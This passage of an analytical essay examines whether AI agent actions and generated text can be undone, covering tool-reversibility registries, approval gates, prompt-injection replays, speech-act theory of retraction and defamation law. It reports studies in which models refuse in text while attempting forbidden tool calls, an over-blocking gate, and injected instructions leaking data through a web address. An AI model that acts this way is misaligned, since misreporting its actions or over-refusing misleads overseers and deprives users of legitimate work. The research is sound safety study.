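*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses scores instead. A human curator describes how each tool's effects might be reversed, and the program turns the description into a number between 0 and 1. A tool with an exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in that description. A tool that reverses its own effect under some condition scores w while the condition holds. A compensable action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. An action scores 0 if it uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside the system. A series of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring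 step, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80. Emailing a certificate to a customer scores 0, so the gate refuses it.

That zero depends on whether the curator counts a correction as an inverse. Curators go through a list of questions in order, and the first match determines the label. The question about an inverse that leaves a named cost comes before the question about outbound messages, so a curator who regarded a correction as that kind of inverse would label the email compensable. At full confidence, the email would then pass the gate if the loss were 0.2 or less. Kang and colleagues put outbound messages in the zero class, so they evidently don't regard a correction that way.

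Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes:

- R0: the action has no external effect
- R1: the earlier state can be restored exactly
- R2: a known further action reaches an accepted equivalent state at a bounded cost
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort
- R4: the action is irreversible

R1 has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The principal, meaning the party whose ability to recover that state is being assessed, must be able to restore it without help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email fails the last condition once it is delivered, even if no one has read it.

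Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. It doesn't qualify for R2, even though a correction is a known further action and takes little effort. A company using their system can lower other labels if it documents a reason, but it can't lower this one while the action remains a disclosure.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) divides agent actions into only two classes, reversible and irreversible. An action is irreversible if the runtime, the software that runs the agent, can't restore the earlier state by itself. Sending an email, posting to a public channel, and deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime doesn't control all count as irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes twelve classes of action for banks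 and insurers. It grades external communication, such as notifying a customer, as "hard to reverse", and moving funds as irreversible.

| Scheme | Label for a sent email | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Revisable by Design* | Compensable | The agent can send a correction |
| Kang and colleagues | Score of 0 | The message leaves the system |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R4, irreversible | An outsider receives the content |
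| *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* | Irreversible | The runtime can't restore the earlier state alone |
| Hsu and colleagues | Hard to reverse | It is external communication |

No one disputes that the sender can't recall a delivered email but can send another. The schemes differ over what a remedy has to restore and who has to be satisfied with it. In *Revisable by Design*, the standard is the user's instructions, so a correction succeeds once it meets the user's wishes, regardless of what the pharmacist thinks of it. Waghmare and Sufi define R2 similarly, as a bounded difference that the principal accepts. They rate email R4 because of a separate rule about disclosure, which overrides that definition.

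A correction repairs the harm from some emails better than others. If an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a correction an hour later repairs nearly everything. If it contains a customer's social security number, a correction is useless because the number was right. If it contains the false sentence about the Mill Street pharmacist, a correction can address the error, but the correction goes to the newcomer, and the pharmacist bears any harm that remains.

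A single label for the email tool puts all three messages in the same class, although "compensable" fits the message about the meeting, "irreversible" fits the one with the social security number, and either could fit the pharmacist's case. Waghmare and Sufi have rules that check a call's arguments, so the label can vary with the details of a request, but checking an address doesn't establish whether a sentence is true.

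### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use MCP, a standard for connecting models to other programs. They labelled 333 tools R0 (no changes), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (the top class). More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore R4. These labels are draft judgments, made with AI assistance, about what the tools could do.

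To check the registry's ratings, the study sampled 150 tools from across the five classes, and Sufi reviewed each one. Two lacked enough evidence for a rating. For the other 148, Sufi's rating matched the registry's in 75 cases, was higher in 67 and was lower in 6. They disagreed most about exact restoration (R1). Of the 31 sampled tools that the registry listed as R1, Sufi confirmed one and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. At the other end of the scale, Sufi confirmed 30 of the 34 sampled R4 labels.

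Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change. Under the specification's convention, when a change incidentally triggers a notification, the label depends on whether someone can recover the change, and the notification doesn't count. Emailing the pharmacist sentence to a neighbourhood group is therefore R4. If the agent instead writes the sentence in a shared document whose software emails the new paragraph to the same group, the label could be lower, although the same people have read the same words. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

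The review is weak evidence for or against accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some of the proposals were wrong, including one that put a browser search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option that writes its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi planned a three-person agreement study, but nobody has carried it out, and they decline to call the 50.7 per cent match rate an accuracy estimate. Still, if a co-author reading his own specification can move 30 of 31 tools out of a class, other organisations are unlikely to apply that class consistently.

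The MCP standard's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four hints that a developer can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or merely additive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with an open world beyond the system. Software must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Sending an email destroys nothing, so only the open-world hint catches it. If an email tool were wrongly marked as closed-world and additive, Waghmare and Sufi's translation of hints into classes would label it R1, exactly restorable.

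No combination of hints translates to R2, because the hints cannot express compensation. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the hints with the registry for 481 tools, and found different labels for 118 of them. The difference affected approval for 61 tools. The hints would have let through 20 that required checking under the registry and stopped 41 that did not.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts each use of a tool, whereas a registry counts tools regardless of how often they are used. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly edit files. The figure covers only tool calls, so it excludes what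 agents told users in ordinary replies.

### What happened when software used the labels

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the rules would have paused the agent for approval. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. The rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the runs.

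The attacker achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the study could tie 29 of these successes to a particular action. A simple rule that requires approval before any write action would have paused 18 of those 29 actions. The reversibility rules, combined with a guard that tracks what the agent has read, would have paused all 29. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simple rule 1,895.

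The perfect score depends on one modelling choice, which is to treat a web request as a way for data to leave. All 11 additional cases rely on it. If the rules treat a web request as ordinary reading, the guard catches 18, the same as the simple rule. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this and don't claim that the guard would stop every attack. But the choice is sensible, because a request that appears only to read a page can also send data. In OpenAI's tax-credit example, the agent leaked a social security number by opening a page whose address contained it.

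The guard counts a few characters in a web address as possible disclosure, which makes it stranger that the guard never examines the many messages to simulated customers in the 1,112 customer-service runs. If an agent wrongly told a customer that a fare was refundable, the replay would record nothing unless the agent also called a tool.

Another set of experiments tested recovery when no outside party was involved. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the software then restored the original from the agent's saved copy. This recovered the original bytes in all four test files but also erased the second writer's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work, but a person had to decide what to do when both edits touched the same line. Text that others have started to build on can therefore be hard to withdraw even when every copy is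 within reach.

*Revisable by Design* directly tested compensation on a benchmark called StreamBench. Agents planned events, arranged travel, or prepared and published reports in tasks of 12 to 15 steps. Partway through, the user asked for something that contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. The proposed method goes back to the earliest conflicting action, compensates for it and replans from there. The main alternative undoes or compensates for everything and starts over.

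A second model graded the results of 1,008 DeepSeek-V3 runs, split among the methods, on a scale from 1 to 5. The proposed method averaged 3.07 and a full restart averaged 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. The restart discarded 11.41 completed steps per run, compared with 0.78 for the proposed method. Agents that accepted the new instructions but left their earlier actions uncorrected averaged 2.78. In one case, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and the agent that corrected its old proposal scored 3, while the agent that didn't scored 1.

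Corrections therefore helped but didn't fully make up for the mistake, since an agent that knew the final instructions from the start scored 3.79. Part of that gap may come from the difficulty of replanning midway rather than from effects of the mistake that the correction left in place. The advantage over leaving the mistake uncorrected also shrank with other models, from 0.33 points with DeepSeek-V3 to 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. Because the tools were simulated, the grader could compare the email bodies with the user's revised wishes, but no recipient had believed the first email or had to decide whether to believe the second. The experiment supports calling an email compensable from the sender's side, but it didn't test whether a correction undoes the effect on the recipient.

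Kang and colleagues tested their gate on the three τ²-bench businesses with six models. The gate raised the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, in 8 of the 18 combinations of business and model. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points. On retail tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had blocked many returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, though customers may well have wanted them. Such effects were the reason for 833 of the gate's 1,745 refusals.

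Even where scores rose, it isn't clear that the reversibility analysis helped. On airline tasks, Kang and colleagues tested a version that recognised only exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so this version refused nearly every change. It still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Kang and colleagues also stress that task scores don't measure prevented harm. Their scheme gives handing a customer over to a human agent a score of 0 too, because it goes outside the system. A gate that blocked every action scored 0 would stop an AI agent from getting help, which is usually the cautious choice.

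### Refusing in words while acting through tools

One defence of labelling only tool calls is that they are a different kind of output from text. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that a model's text can be inconsistent with its tool calls. They tested six models current in early 2026, giving them tools for work in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure and asking for things the rules forbade. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried patient records and exported a document.

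The study analysed 17,420 runs. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, all six models sometimes attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final text. This happened 219 times, or in about 5 per cent of the runs that asked for something forbidden under those instructions. Instructions that encouraged tool use made this mismatch much worse for some models. Under those instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 runs, but it had also attempted the forbidden call in 211 of them (79 per cent). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7.2 per cent.

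Some of these cases may not be hypocrisy. The tool call comes before the final text, so a model may fetch the records and then, based on their contents, decline to repeat them. The tools were also mock-ups that returned everything to anyone, without the logins and permissions of a real system. Still, a refusal in the text is poor evidence that the model took no action. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that tool definitions state whether an action is reversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's registry is meant to supply that information.

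This is good evidence for checking tool calls separately, but not for leaving text unchecked. If a safe reply doesn't guarantee safe calls, there is little reason to expect safe calls to guarantee a safe reply. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that a harmful text "can be filtered or ignored", whereas a forbidden call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. Yet in one of their test conditions a monitoring program blocked forbidden calls before they ran, so both can be filtered, as long as this happens before the text is delivered or the call is executed. A reader can ignore a harmful text only if they know something is wrong with it.

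Their ranking of failures also counts against the contrast. They reserve the highest severity for runs in which a model makes a forbidden call and personal data then appears in its reply, so they treat fetching the data and revealing it in text as worse than fetching it alone.

### Why ordinary replies have no label

Hsu and colleagues come closest to classifying replies. They grade drafts and recommendations prepared for a person as "fully reversible". The other schemes label tool calls and have no class for what a model tells its user.

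One practical reason for this is that a registry can describe a tool by its name, arguments and documentation, but every reply goes out through the same channel, whether it is a soup recipe or an accusation of forgery. Any single label for that channel would be wrong most of the time. The suggested policy for R4 is that an agent should never act without approval. If that policy applied to replies, a person would have to approve every sentence a public chatbot wrote, which nobody would accept. This is a good reason not to label the channel, but it doesn't settle whether a particular reply can be undone, and the email tool carries just as wide a range of content.

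Human review is a better reason to call generated text reversible, and it was Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's best argument. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a bank employee asks for a draft email explaining a fee change, edits it and sends it. The draft changes nothing until it is sent, so "fully reversible" is right. Elsewhere in their scheme, though, Hsu and colleagues count an agent as properly supervised only if the logs show that people take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what it proposes. If people approve by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier. By the same standard, human review doesn't make a recommendation reversible in practice if staff always accept it.

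The newcomer is the text's intended reader, not someone reviewing a draft, and to the company that runs the assistant she is a member of the public. Hsu and colleagues list "notify a customer" as an example of communication that is hard to reverse. The sentence about the pharmacist would therefore be fully reversible as a note to an employee but hard to reverse as an answer to a customer, a defensible result that depends on who reads it.

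Other schemes exclude generated text by definition. *Revisable by Design* defines agents as systems that use tools in several steps, and it models the reasoning an agent emits as a change to the agent's internal state only. But the proposal relies on users who watch that output arrive, realise that the agent has misunderstood them and step in. The text therefore changes what the user does next, and the formal model has no way to represent this effect.

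POLAR's wider design includes a router, unused in the evaluation, that determines from the user's request whether the safety gate is needed. Requests that need only a text answer, such as "Which pharmacy should I use?", skip the gate. Because the router runs before the model has written anything, it can't take account of the claims in the answer.

Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration would apply to replies without being reworded. They require that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state, so an answer shown on a stranger's screen fails them just as an email does. R2 would then be the only remaining class that includes a remedy, and the answer would belong there only if a second message could make up for the first.

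## Philosophical analysis: what a speaker can take back

Philosophers of language have studied what happens to a remark when its speaker takes it back. This question is narrower than whether a second message can make up for the first. Their answer depends on distinguishing several things that a remark does at once.

### Three layers of one remark

J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) distinguishes three acts that a speaker performs in saying something. Suppose a neighbour tells a newcomer that the pharmacist on Mill Street lost her licence for forging prescriptions. The *locution* is the utterance of those words with that meaning. The *illocution* is what the neighbour does in saying them, which is to assert something and accuse someone. The *perlocution* is what the neighbour does by saying them, which is to make the newcomer believe the story, feel uneasy and take her prescriptions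 elsewhere.

An illocution normally needs *uptake*, meaning that the hearer understands both the words and what the speaker is doing with them. If the newcomer thinks the neighbour is describing last night's television drama, the accusation fails even though she heard the same words. For written text, uptake happens when somebody reads it. A sender who recalls an unread email has no accusation to take back, because nobody has understood the email as one.

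John Searle later sorted illocutions into five classes, and *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the output of language models. Representatives describe how things are. Directives try to get the hearer to do something, and commissives, such as promises, bind the speaker to do something. Expressives convey an attitude, as an apology does. Declarations change a state of affairs by announcing the change, as "You're fired" does when a boss says it.

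The last class, declarations, matters for agents. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a human-resources agent that dismissed an employee when someone had only asked for advice. The dismissal was a declaration or something very like one. They contrast it with a chatbot's informational failures, but a dismissal can consist entirely of words.

Illocutions and perlocutions also come about differently. In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto follows the philosopher Marina Sbisà in treating illocutions as changes in people's rights and obligations. A promise obliges the speaker and entitles the hearer to complain if the speaker breaks it, while an order obliges the hearer. An assertion commits the speaker to having reasons for it. The hearer may ask for them, criticise the speaker if they are weak, and repeat the claim on the speaker's authority.

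These changes take effect as soon as the act succeeds. The newcomer is entitled to ask "How do you know?" whether or not she believes the story. Whether she believes it depends on how much she trusts the neighbour and what else she has heard.

### Annulling, retracting and amending

Caponetto distinguishes three ways of undoing an illocution.

To *annul* an act is to establish that it never took effect. One of Caponetto's examples is a wedding conducted by a fake priest, where the couple think they are married until the fraud is discovered. Annulment requires a fatal flaw in the original act, and nobody can annul the same act twice. Annulling a marriage takes a court or a church, but an offer of a lift is annulled as soon as both people see that the car is gone. If the human-resources agent had no authority to dismiss anyone, the company can annul the dismissal, which means the employee never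 lost the job, though they may have spent a night believing they had.

*Retracting* an act means ending the effects of an act that succeeded. In November 2000, Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, and the concession stood until Gore withdrew it as the margin in Florida narrowed.

To *amend* an act is to adjust its content or its strength. A witness at O. J. Simpson's trial adjusted the content by changing "She clung on to me" to "she collapsed on me". A speaker can adjust the strength by, for example, turning an assertion into a guess. Only the original speaker can amend an act, the original act must have succeeded, and the new version has to be a stronger or weaker act of a similar kind. The neighbour can weaken "She lost her licence" to "I think she lost her licence", but can't amend it into a promise.

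Retraction is the most relevant of the three to a false answer, and Caponetto sets eight conditions for it. Six are necessary:

- The speaker performed the original act earlier.
- The original act succeeded, although it may have had a lesser defect. A liar can retract a lie.
- The person retracting it is the original speaker, or speaks for the same organisation.
- The relevant audience receives the retraction and recognises it as one.
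- The effects of the original act are still in force.
- Those effects are of a kind that somebody can end.

The other two conditions are that the speaker sincerely wants to undo the act and believes the retraction will undo it, and that the speaker later behaves consistently with having undone it. A retraction that fails one of these two conditions is defective but still counts as a retraction.

The audience condition means that nobody can retract a promise while alone. A speaker who makes a claim to a large public can't reach everyone who read it, so Caponetto requires the retraction to go through a suitable channel. For example, a philosopher has to withdraw a published claim in a scientific venue, not while chatting in a bar. By the same reasoning, a company whose model writes directly to a public web page would have to withdraw a false sentence on that page, since an apology to the one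 reader who complained wouldn't reach the relevant audience.

The condition that only the original speaker can retract an assertion limits retraction more severely. If the newcomer posts the story in a local group as her own claim, she has made a new assertion that only she can retract. Once a text has been passed on, its first author can't withdraw all the commitments others have made to it, let alone change what their readers think.

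A speaker can also retract a claim without calling it false. John MacFarlane describes retraction as undoing the changes in commitment that the original act made, and he points out that a speaker can retract without conceding any fault in having spoken. A speaker may even still believe the claim but retract it because the evidence turned out to be weak. "I take that back, I can't support it" is therefore a complete retraction. The newcomer now knows that the neighbour no longer vouches for the story, but she doesn't know that the pharmacist's licence is valid. For that she needs a correction, which withdraws the old assertion and adds a new one.

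Philosophers disagree about how much the hearer has to contribute to a retraction. Caponetto holds that retracting an assertion requires the audience to recognise the retraction, and that retracting some other acts, such as a knight's oath of lifelong loyalty to a queen, also requires the audience's consent. In *Nevermind*, Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024) treat every retraction as a proposal that the hearer can reject. If the hearer accepts it, the common ground (what the participants jointly take for granted) returns to an earlier state, which they can work out from the record of the conversation.

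An agent that truncates its context loses the record of what it wrote in the part removed. *Revisable by Design* counts truncation as a rollback, but truncation makes retraction harder, because an assistant with no record of mentioning Mill Street can't tell what it would be withdrawing. If the newcomer asks, the assistant may reply that it never wrote that. Caponetto classes this reply as a denial, which is an attempt to avoid responsibility for a remark, whereas retracting a remark means accepting responsibility for it.

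### The layered argument and five test cases

Together, these points support the view that the same text is reversible in one respect and not in another. A remark has illocutionary effects, which are commitments and entitlements, and perlocutionary effects, such as beliefs, distress and lost business. A successful retraction is enough to end the illocutionary effects but not the perlocutionary ones. Caponetto observes that withdrawing an assertion that made someone angry doesn't make the anger disappear.

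The first kind is reversible in the same sense as deleting a file that has a backup. Caponetto calls retraction "retrospective" but not "retroactive", because it ends a commitment from that point on but can't change the fact that the speaker was once committed. Restoring a file has the same limit, since it can't change the fact that someone deleted it.

The claim about the second kind is easy to exaggerate. The argument shows only that a retraction isn't guaranteed to remove a belief. Caponetto accepts that a retraction can help to remedy the causal consequences of a remark or even reverse them. The newcomer might drop the belief the moment she hears "I take that back". The conclusion that nothing can undo the effect on her would need evidence about readers, which the argument doesn't supply.

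The table applies the argument to five kinds of act, assuming for now that an assistant can perform them.

| Act | Example | What a retraction ends | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "The pharmacist lost her licence." | The commitment to give reasons, and the reader's right to repeat the claim on the assistant's authority | The belief, and whatever the reader did because of it |
| Promise | "I'll remind you when your tablets run low." | The obligation to send a reminder | The reader has stopped counting her tablets |
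| Insult | "Only an idiot would miss that." | Very little | The hurt |
| Disclosed secret | A customer's social security number, sent to a stranger | The commitment to the number being right | The stranger's knowledge of it |
| Instruction | "Take two tablets tonight." | The reader's reason to comply, if she hasn't yet done so | The effects of any tablets she has taken |

The instruction is the clearest example of why timing matters. Caponetto holds that a speaker can't retract an order once the hearer has carried it out, because the obligation has already ended, leaving nothing to cancel. A retraction can prevent all of the harm if it reaches the reader before they swallow the tablets, but it cancels nothing afterwards. When software executes an instruction immediately, there is almost no time to retract it.

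A promise has a similar time limit, since it lapses once the speaker keeps it. The speaker arguably also owes the hearer an explanation for withdrawing it. But most of the damage from a broken promise comes later, so if an assistant withdraws its offer of a reminder while the reader still has tablets, she is almost where she was and only has to start counting again. Assertions have no time limit, so the neighbour remains answerable for the story about the pharmacist indefinitely and can withdraw it even ten years later, although by then that may do the pharmacist little good.

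It is hard to say what retracting the insult would cancel. Caponetto gives greetings as an example of acts that may be impossible to retract, since a speaker who has shown recognition of someone can't un-show it, and the same seems true of contempt. An apology may help, but it is a new act about the insult and leaves the insult's effects formally in place. Caponetto also mentions philosophers who argue that slurs change what people feel permitted to do to a group, in ways that are very difficult to reverse.

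Corvi and colleagues make a stronger claim about when such harm occurs. They treat all harms from language systems as perlocutionary effects and divide these into first-order effects, which occur when the system generates the output, and second-order effects, which come later. They class entrenching a harmful social hierarchy as a first-order effect, because a system entrenches the hierarchy whenever it reproduces it. This is plausible for a chat reply that appears on the screen as the model writes it, but much less so for a demeaning sentence that a filter deletes before anyone sees it, since that sentence has changed nobody's standing. Their use of "generation" seems to cover generation, delivery and reading, which are separate stages here.

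The secret is the hardest to retract because the number is correct and the stranger can use it without anyone vouching for it. The only message that could remove the stranger's knowledge is a convincing lie, such as a claim that the number belongs to someone else. Asking the stranger to keep the number private might limit the damage by giving them a new obligation, but they would still know everything the assistant disclosed.

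The table is about readers, so it doesn't show a difficulty with the assertion. Speech creates obligations between speaker and hearer. The neighbour owes the newcomer reasons, and the newcomer can accept a retraction and consider the matter closed. The pharmacist was never part of the exchange. Under Caponetto's conditions, the neighbour could perfectly retract the accusation without the pharmacist ever learning of the accusation or the retraction. Her entire loss is perlocutionary, so a retraction at the layer where it works best doesn't directly help her. Defamation law, by contrast, gives the subject of a false statement a claim of her own.

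### Whether a model performs such acts at all

A chatbot's sentence may not have a speaker in the required sense. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against the view that chatbots can make assertions, the speech act that matters most for the pharmacist.

Those who argue that chatbots make assertions point out that developers fine-tune them to be informative, and that people keep using them because they often are. Chatbots also appear to switch between stating, asking, warning and storytelling. Researchers who complain that a model "hallucinates" assume that it presents some of its output as fact, since nobody objects to invented events in a story the user requested. Chatbots also behave much like people who make assertions, in that they defend and explain their claims and withdraw those that a user shows to be unsupported.

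Against this, Williams and Bayne describe four objections: chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, don't keep track of what their hearers think, and aren't subject to the norms that govern assertion. They cite the philosopher Gubelmann among those who press the point about intentions. On that view, speaking is a kind of acting, and acting requires an intention, which language models lack. One test is whether a wrong answer could be deliberate. A human adviser who sends a customer to the wrong shop may have made a mistake or may be protecting a friend's business. If a chatbot can only go wrong by malfunctioning, then it has no goals of its own and isn't speaking.

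Williams and Bayne reply that beliefs and intentions come in degrees. They cite experiments on two LLaMA models in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. Something that resembles a belief therefore influences what these models write. This makes it harder to deny outright that they have mental states, though it doesn't show that they intend anything.

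They concede more on the third objection, because the tests they cite found that models reasoned unreliably about other people's minds. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) gives a version of the objection that depends less on test scores. It argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires this ability, and that speech acts require understanding other minds. The argument depends mostly on the first step, which is an empirical claim about systems that developers keep improving.

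The objection about norms is the most closely connected to retraction. Williams and Bayne report Butlin and Viebahn's argument that only something others can sanction can make assertions. This requires that hearers keep track of its credibility, that it be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, but not the third. They compare such chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to criticism but has no interests that criticism could harm.

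Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are proto-asserters, a category they base on small children. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" has some, but not all, of the abilities that assertion requires. If chatbots are similar, their retractions are presumably also partial. When the toddler later shakes her head and says "park", her parents change their minds about where she went, but nobody would say she has released herself from a commitment.

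### The company as speaker

Another answer is that the speaker is someone other than the machine. Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his. Green and Michel apply this idea to a police robot that issues traffic fines on behalf of its department.

If the company behind an assistant is the speaker, its staff could withdraw the sentence about the pharmacist long after the conversation ended, because organisations can retract what earlier staff said. In 2018 the head of Amnesty International withdrew an award that the organisation had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009, before he took office. Caponetto accepts this as a retraction because Amnesty was the speaker both times.

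Williams and Bayne doubt that the comparison holds for general-purpose chatbots. The father knows what he sent his daughter to say, but no one at the company chose the sentence about Mill Street or knows that it exists. Green and Michel's account works best where an organisation has endorsed everything a system will say in a defined role, as a police department might with fines. That includes some customer-service agents but not most open-ended chat.

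Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues from the user's perspective against the view that the company is the speaker. In one of his examples, a future version of Amazon's Alexa, marketed as a device that learns from its mistakes, fails to turn on the oven at six o'clock. Amazon's technicians find no defect, so Amazon is answerable only for the general quality of the product. Yet the user feels that someone owes her an explanation. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, and he prefers to extend it.

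His example is persuasive about the cold dinner because the user bought the device and accepted the learning period. "It still needs to learn" is a poor answer to the pharmacist, who is losing customers and never used the product or agreed to let it learn. Löhr's gap concerns what a speaker owes a hearer, and he allows that companies can be responsible in other ways, for example when a chatbot makes racist remarks. So the company might owe the pharmacist something even if it never asserted anything to the newcomer.

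Nickel left another possibility open, writing that responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". TsviBT (2025) takes the last option in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, describing a sentence from a language model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Someone who testifies, by contrast, stakes their reputation on the claim and stays available for questions.

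The post's best argument is about how claims spread. Suppose Bob and Carol each call Alice dishonest, and both are relying on Eve. People who can trace both stories to Eve know that they have one witness instead of two, and can go back and question her. Text from a model often reads like a summary of what everybody knows, with no one to trace it to. This also makes retraction harder. If Eve takes her story back, listeners can work out which other claims depended on it, but they can't do this for a rumour that began with a model, because there is no witness to trace it to.

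Some commenters on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* thought its argument was too broad. One contrasted a number that disproves a mathematical conjecture, which anybody can check and which would be just as valuable if a model produced it, with interviews about war crimes in Vietnam, which would then be worthless. Another pointed out that a person who writes "I checked this summary and it is accurate" has given testimony about the summary, whoever wrote it. Both points seem right, and the second suggests a practical remedy, since a person who vouches for a model's text can retract it. Neither exception covers the sentence about the pharmacist, because the newcomer can't easily check it and nobody vouched for it.

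In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton treats the answer as relative to the framework one adopts, and observes that theories built around human speakers often fit these systems badly. Uncertainty about whether models speak already affects human correspondence. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives a promise or a job offer by email has in fact received one, now that a model may have written it.

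### If nobody is committed

If the sceptics are right and the assistant asserted nothing when it wrote about the pharmacist, it has nothing to retract, because a speaker can retract only an act that succeeded. The nearest remedy is annulment, in which someone points out that the apparent assertion was never one.

Caponetto describes a fake police officer who orders a driver to hand over her documents, then withdraws the order as she reaches for her wallet. The order was void, so the withdrawal is void too. An assistant's "I take that back" would be equally empty. But the driver still reached for her wallet, and the newcomer may still move her prescriptions because of a sentence nobody vouched for.

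Scepticism about machine speech therefore gives no reason to think that generated text is harmless or easy to undo. If a machine's text carries no commitments, it lacks the part of speech that a speaker could reliably cancel, but it can still cause the same beliefs and injuries. The newcomer would also be worse off than with a human neighbour, whom she could ask for reasons and hold to the answer.

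Even an empty retraction can change the newcomer's mind. A thermometer makes no commitments, yet people stop believing its first reading when it shows a different one, provided they trust the second reading more. A message from the assistant that the pharmacist's licence is valid could likewise work as evidence, even if the assistant doesn't count as a speaker. Whether models can assert things matters much more to who owes the newcomer a correction than to whether the correction works.

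A model's retraction has a further weakness on any of these views, which is that the model may later repeat what it withdrew. Quill Kukla and Dan Steinberg imagine a technology executive who publicly withdraws the claim that women make bad programmers but keeps hiring only men. They hold that the retraction fails, while Caponetto thinks it succeeds, though defectively, because a reporter could no longer properly demand evidence for the claim. An assistant can be similarly inconsistent without bad faith. It may withdraw the sentence about the pharmacist on Monday and write it to another newcomer on Tuesday, since, as one commenter on the testimony post noted, a model learns nothing from an exchange unless someone changes its weights. Caponetto and her opponents would disagree about the status of Monday's retraction, but the second newcomer has read the accusation either way.

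Conceptual analysis can't be used to estimate how large these effects are or how long they last. The newcomer might forget the accusation as soon as the assistant corrects it, or she might accept the correction and still avoid the shop for years. Both outcomes are consistent with Austin's and Caponetto's accounts, and only observing actual readers can show which is more common.

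## Court rulings on defamation: harm at publication

On the philosophers' account of retraction, a speaker could withdraw the story about the pharmacist without her ever hearing of it. Defamation law, however, gives the right to sue to the person the statement describes, so she can sue even if she took no part in the conversation. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the written form is called libel.

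Judges have long had to decide when a defamatory statement becomes a legal wrong. Since 2023, claimants have asked them to apply the answer to generated text, where only one user may ever see a particular wording.

### Why one reader is enough

Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge's ruling on Google's AI tools, lists what a claimant has to show under that state's law:

- the statement is defamatory, meaning that it tends to lower the claimant's reputation
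- the defendant published it to a third party
- it refers to the claimant
- the third party understood its defamatory character
- the claimant suffered injury

Most generated text fails at least one part of this test. A weather forecast does not refer to anyone, and the pharmacist's opening hours do not harm her reputation. The argument that text is irreversible because nobody can unread it implies that even a soup recipe is irreversible. Courts avoid this problem because they consider what a text says as well as who has seen it.

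In defamation law, a statement is published once it is communicated to at least one person other than its subject, even if it is never released to the public. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reproduces a court brief that quotes Georgia's version of this rule. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that delivering a chatbot's reply to a single user may count as publication if the company is considered the speaker.

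One reader is enough for publication because a reputation consists of what other people think of someone. Once a customer has read and understood an accusation that her pharmacist forged prescriptions, the pharmacist's standing with her is at risk. An apology the next day may reduce what the company that published it owes, but she has already read the accusation.

The legal boundary therefore falls close to the moment of reading. A sentence reaches no third party if a filter deletes it before delivery, and no one understands it if it is delivered but never read, although courts sometimes presume a reader. Adams cites a federal appeals ruling that the subject of an article in a circulated periodical needn't show that anyone read it. Delaware also requires only that a third party *would* understand the statement as defamatory. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the reader believed it or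 acted on it.

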